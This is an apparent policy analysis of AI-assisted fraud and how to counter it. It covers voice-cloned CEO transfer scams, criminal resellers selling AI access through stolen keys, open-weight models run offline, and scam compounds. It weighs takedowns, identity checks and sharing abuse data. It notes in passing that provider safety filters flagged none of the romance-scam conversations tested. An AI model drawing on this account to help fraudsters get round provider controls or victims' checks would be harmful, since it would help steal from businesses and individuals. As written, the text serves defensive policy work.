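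Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Fully automated emails and emails written by human experts each got 54 per cent of recipients to click, against 12 per cent in a control group. But the study split 101 participants into four groups of about 25, so either 54 per cent figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

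In one small study, an AI did better than people at winning trust. Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, but one was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. The human partners had only six hours of training, so the gap might be smaller against an experienced fraudster. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, and neither asked for money.

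Voice cloning is also good enough to fool many listeners. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. Listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same person thought they were one speaker about 80 per cent of the time. Other listeners, asked whether a single voice was real, recognised 61 per cent of the clones but mistook a third of the real voices for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who heard the openings of scam calls did worse than chance.

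The listeners in Barrington's study did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. A finance manager who talks to the director every day is probably harder to fool with a clone of the director's voice than one who joined last month.

### The four arrangements compared

Nobody has measured how quickly fraud rings can replace their AI, so these times are estimates:

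| Arrangement | What the authorities can seize | Who holds the evidence | Time to replace the AI | What the ring still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts at an AI provider | None of the AI equipment, but the provider can close the accounts | The AI provider | Minutes | Domains, telephone routes, advertisements, payments |
| Access through a criminal reseller | The reseller's website, servers and money | The reseller, its AI suppliers and the messaging app where it sells | Hours for customers; days or weeks for the reseller | The same as above for customers; stolen accounts, buyers and payments for the reseller |
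| An open-weight model | The computer, if police can find it | The ring itself, and the hosting company if it rents the computer | Hours | Domains, telephone routes, advertisements, payments |
| A compound where AI helps workers | Buildings, telephones, computers and the owners' property | The compound, its workers and the AI provider | Minutes, and work can continue without it | Labour, an internet connection, social media accounts, advertisements, payments |

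A fraud ring with ordinary accounts uses the AI provider's equipment, so police have nothing to seize. But the provider may hold better evidence than any other company involved. Its records can include payment details, login IP addresses and the text of each request, which may name the victim or the bank account that will receive the money. A VPN makes the IP addresses less useful but does not hide the rest. The ring can register again or move to a competitor within minutes, so closing its accounts achieves little unless the provider also preserves the records and alerts the bank.

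Takedowns work best against resellers. A reseller has to be easy for customers to find, and one seizure can interrupt many fraud rings at once. The reseller's records may also be the only ones that identify its buyers, because when it sells access through stolen keys, the AI company can identify only the legitimate customers the keys were stolen from. The fraud rings can switch to another seller within hours, as many of Tycoon's customers apparently did, but the reseller needs longer to recover because it has to find new keys and win back its buyers' trust.

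Some sellers offer many other fraud services besides AI. The United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), finds that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals. INTERPOL describes marketplaces that combine money laundering, phishing tools, fake trading sites and chatbots for grooming victims. In one pattern, networks in Eastern Europe sell phishing kits to scam compounds in South-East Asia, which pay networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds, so police in any one of these regions can reach only part of the business.

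A fraud ring can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending requests to any AI company. Czybik and colleagues ran their models locally because a careful attacker would do the same. However, their smaller models wrote badly structured emails until the researchers trained them on examples from GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. A company that hosts a model might therefore see some of a ring's preparation, but the ring can then run its trained model without that company.

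If police seize the computer running a fraud ring's AI model, the ring can load a copy of the model onto another computer within hours. A hosting company that rented out the computer should preserve its contents before disconnecting it, because they may be the only record of what the ring did. Measures against the ring's domains and bank accounts remain just as effective.

A scam compound can do without AI more easily than anything else it relies on. Workers who lost ChatGPT could go back to their scripts and ordinary translation software, though they would write less convincingly in languages such as Arabic or Portuguese. Raiding a compound or cutting its internet connection does more damage, and action against the owners' property can make it harder to start again. INTERPOL (2026) has set up a task force, Operation Shadow Storm, because the leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies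 even after police close a site.

Scam compounds may not depend on labour for long. If AI replaced all the workers who find victims and win their trust, the 300-person division in Myanmar would need only about 39 people, who could work from an ordinary office. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure on compounds to speed up the switch to AI. The captives still need rescuing, but investigators should also trace the AI accounts and payments they find in a raid, because the gang can keep using them elsewhere.

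Fraud rings of every kind can also find victims through advertisements. Platforms can ask advertisers for identity and payment details before showing their advertisements, but criminals have learned to get past such checks. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* reports a 42 per cent rise in incidents in which criminals spread malicious software through legitimate advertising networks.

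### A cloned voice asks for a transfer

Suppose someone abroad calls the finance manager of a machinery firm in Ohio, using what appears to be a local number and a voice that sounds like the managing director's. The caller asks the manager to send $400,000 to a new supplier's bank account in Hong Kong within two hours. An invoice then arrives from a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter.

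Before the call, the gang needs a recording of the director, and INTERPOL reports that ten seconds is enough. A company that sells voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, but this does not stop a gang with an open-weight voice model. A court could seize the website of a criminal who sells cloned voices, and foreign police could arrest the gang for an earlier theft, but either would take months to prepare. Consumer agencies might notice similar complaints in several countries and warn businesses. Sanctions might have led the bank in Hong Kong to close the gang's account. The American carrier that lets the call into the country must check the foreign company that sends it, but may have no reason to suspect this call. The firm can protect itself more cheaply with a rule that nobody makes a payment because of an incoming call alone.

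**During the call**, courts, police and consumer agencies can't act because they don't know about it. Listening for awkward pauses won't do much to help the finance manager spot the fake voice. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that software can convert live speech into another person's voice with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, so the caller can answer questions naturally.

A program could listen to calls for signs of fraud, and *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tested one that can make useful predictions before a call ends. But its English test calls used scripted conversations and synthetic voices, and the researchers have not shown that it works on a mobile phone. They advise against blocking calls automatically because of false alarms. The program would also have to listen to private conversations. The finance manager can check more reliably whether the call is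 genuine by hanging up and ringing the director's usual number. If the manager doesn't do this, the firm's bank can still question or delay the payment.

**In the first day**, the firm's bank can ask the bank in Hong Kong to hold the money. Police can also use I-GRIP, INTERPOL's system for stopping payments across borders. I-GRIP received more than 1,000 requests a year worldwide in 2024 and 2025, so it can deal with only a tiny share of international fraud. If the gang has already bought stablecoins, the issuer may be able to freeze them.

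Other measures taken that day mainly protect the next victim or help the investigation. The registrar can suspend the lookalike domain. Investigators can ask the American carrier where the call came from, and it has 24 hours to answer. If they know which AI provider the gang used, they can ask it to preserve its records. A consumer agency can share the complaint with foreign partners. A court order against the gang's servers would normally take longer, and sanctions would take longer still.

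**After a month**, the gang has probably moved any money that nobody froze. A formal request for foreign evidence may take at least five more months. If the gang used the same servers against other firms, a company such as Microsoft might sue, and the Ohio firm could join as a plaintiff, as H2-Pharma did. The FTC could demand records from an American carrier on behalf of a foreign consumer agency. If police identify the caller, they can ask for an arrest or pass the evidence to the caller's country. Sanctions become an option if that country protects the gang and the gang has valuable property abroad.

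If a fraudster disguises their voice with voice-conversion software, a recording of the call may help identify them. Converted speech retains acoustic traces of the original speaker, according to *Expose Your Disguise*, so investigators might be able to compare it with a suspect's voice. This method does not work on text-to-speech audio, which has no human speaker to trace.

How the gang got its AI matters little to the firm on the first day, when recovering the money depends on the banks. A month later, investigators may find a suspect through records from a hosted account, a reseller's customer list or a worker who has escaped from a compound. If the gang ran the model on its own laptop, they will have to rely on evidence from the call, the domain and the money.

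### Where the botnet comparison fails

Botnet takedowns work because infected computers need instructions from a distant server, which an open-weight model doesn't. A court can order a website to stop offering the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The US government could send a stop command to computers infected with Coreflood, but nobody can send one to a model on a disconnected laptop. The developer also can't see who is using the copies, so defenders have no equivalent of the list of infected computers that a sinkhole provides.

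Phishing kits and the source code of attack-for-hire sites are a closer comparison, because they also keep working after the seller is arrested. Police can still act against the people who use a copy, and against their domains and bank accounts, but only one ring at a time.

Losing half its machines can halve the spam a botnet sends, but a gang that clones voices needs only one computer and one employee who believes the call. The number of servers or accounts that police disable is therefore an even worse measure of success against voice cloning than it was against botnets.

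Many criminal services now sell through messaging channels, which domain seizures don't affect. *A Bulletproof Business?* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) examined 1.1 million Telegram messages sent in 167 criminal communities between January 2023 and March 2025. The study's software classified 207,244 of them as advertisements for servers, mail-sending systems and similar equipment, but sample checks suggested that roughly a fifth of these were misclassified.

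Half of the advertisements appeared in one community. If Telegram closed it, buyers would have more trouble finding sellers, much as they did when HackForums closed its section for attack services. But five of the ten busiest sellers also advertised in other communities, and the rest could join one. The 50 busiest accounts posted 48 per cent of the advertisements, so it would make sense to act against them as well, although the researchers could not see how much any of them sold.

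Fraud that uses a hosted AI model is in one respect easier to police than a botnet. The fraud ring sends every request to a lawful company, whose own software has to process it. The operators of the Cutwail botnet sent commands from servers they controlled, and the companies that rented out those servers normally had no reason to read the commands.

### Whether AI helps criminals rebuild faster than investigators can act

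Microsoft reports that criminals use AI to set up and repair servers, create lookalike domains and rewrite malicious software. It also says AI cut some of its investigators' analysis in the Amadey and StealC case from hours or days to minutes. Microsoft has not published a controlled comparison for either side, and the time each side saves depends on delays in the rest of its work.

Attack-for-hire sites lost far more from customers leaving than from downtime, so rebuilding faster would have helped them little. Rebuilding quickly matters more to groups that steal directly from victims.

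A gang that loses its bank account has to wait for another bank's checks. Using AI to write code faster doesn't shorten that wait, but AI may help the gang pass the checks. INTERPOL has seen more synthetic identities, which combine real people's details with invented ones. Microsoft has found North Korean workers using AI to put their faces into stolen identity documents. If such forgeries also work at banks, they would weaken one of the few measures that fraudsters have found slow and expensive to get around.

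Faster analysis helps investigators most when analysis is what delays them. Microsoft got its order against the operators of Amadey and StealC one day after filing, so finishing the analysis earlier could bring the seizure forward by nearly as much. A prosecutor who finishes the analysis two days earlier but then waits six months for foreign records saves only about 1 per cent of the time. AI could help draft and translate the request for those records, but officials and judges in both countries would still have to approve it.

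### Checking who the customers are

AI and cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for an identity document before they could use certain models through its programming interface.

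Identity checks alone would probably only slightly slow a ring that keeps opening accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds often set up social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. If an identity for an AI account costs $100 and the account lasts 50 days, the check costs the ring $2 a day. If the provider detects the fraud and closes the account after one day, the check costs the ring $100 a day. Identity checks are therefore much more useful to a provider that also detects abuse quickly.

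Customer checks would not have stopped Storm-2139, which used the keys of real customers who would have passed any check. They also do nothing about a model that a fraud ring runs on its own computer. A ring that rents computers would face a check, but only if the rule also covered resellers such as RedVDS. Operators could still move to a country without such a rule.

Identity checks at an AI company also raise privacy problems that are less serious at a bank. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and some would not ask under their real names. Dissidents have good reason to fear that a government will demand the records. Criminals could steal the passport scans and use them for more fraud. People without identity documents would lose access.

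These objections are persuasive against checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot, but weaker for services especially useful to fraudsters, such as cloning another person's voice, large-scale automated access or renting dozens of machines. A separate company could verify the customer and keep the identity record, so that the AI provider would know only that the customer had passed the check. Police could obtain the name from that company with a court order.

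### Sharing information about abuse

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee want a reporting framework that would let companies in different industries and public agencies share information about fraud. American law already protects financial institutions that tell one another about suspected money laundering, but it doesn't extend that protection to other companies. European data protection law accepts preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but a company must still show that it needs to share the data and that the customer's interests don't outweigh its own.

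AI companies first have to recognise the fraud, which is difficult from the text alone. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which flagged none of them because a friendly conversation looks harmless. A provider would do better to look for patterns, such as one account writing affectionate messages to 40 people in six languages. But to find them, it has to examine honest customers' conversations more closely too.

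An AI provider can share bank account numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and lookalike domains without sharing the conversations they came from. These details reveal less about a person and are easier for other companies to act on. If a provider had found the Hong Kong account number in the gang's draft invoice, it could have warned the bank before anyone called the firm in Ohio, and the number alone would have been enough.

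Sharing even an account number can harm someone if the report is wrong or the account belongs to an unwitting money mule. Each report should include the reason for suspicion and expire unless confirmed, and the account holder should be able to challenge it. AI companies should normally release the conversations only to police with a court order. If a fraud ring runs an open-weight model, AI companies have nothing to report, so banks, carriers and registrars would have to detect the ring by sharing information with one another.
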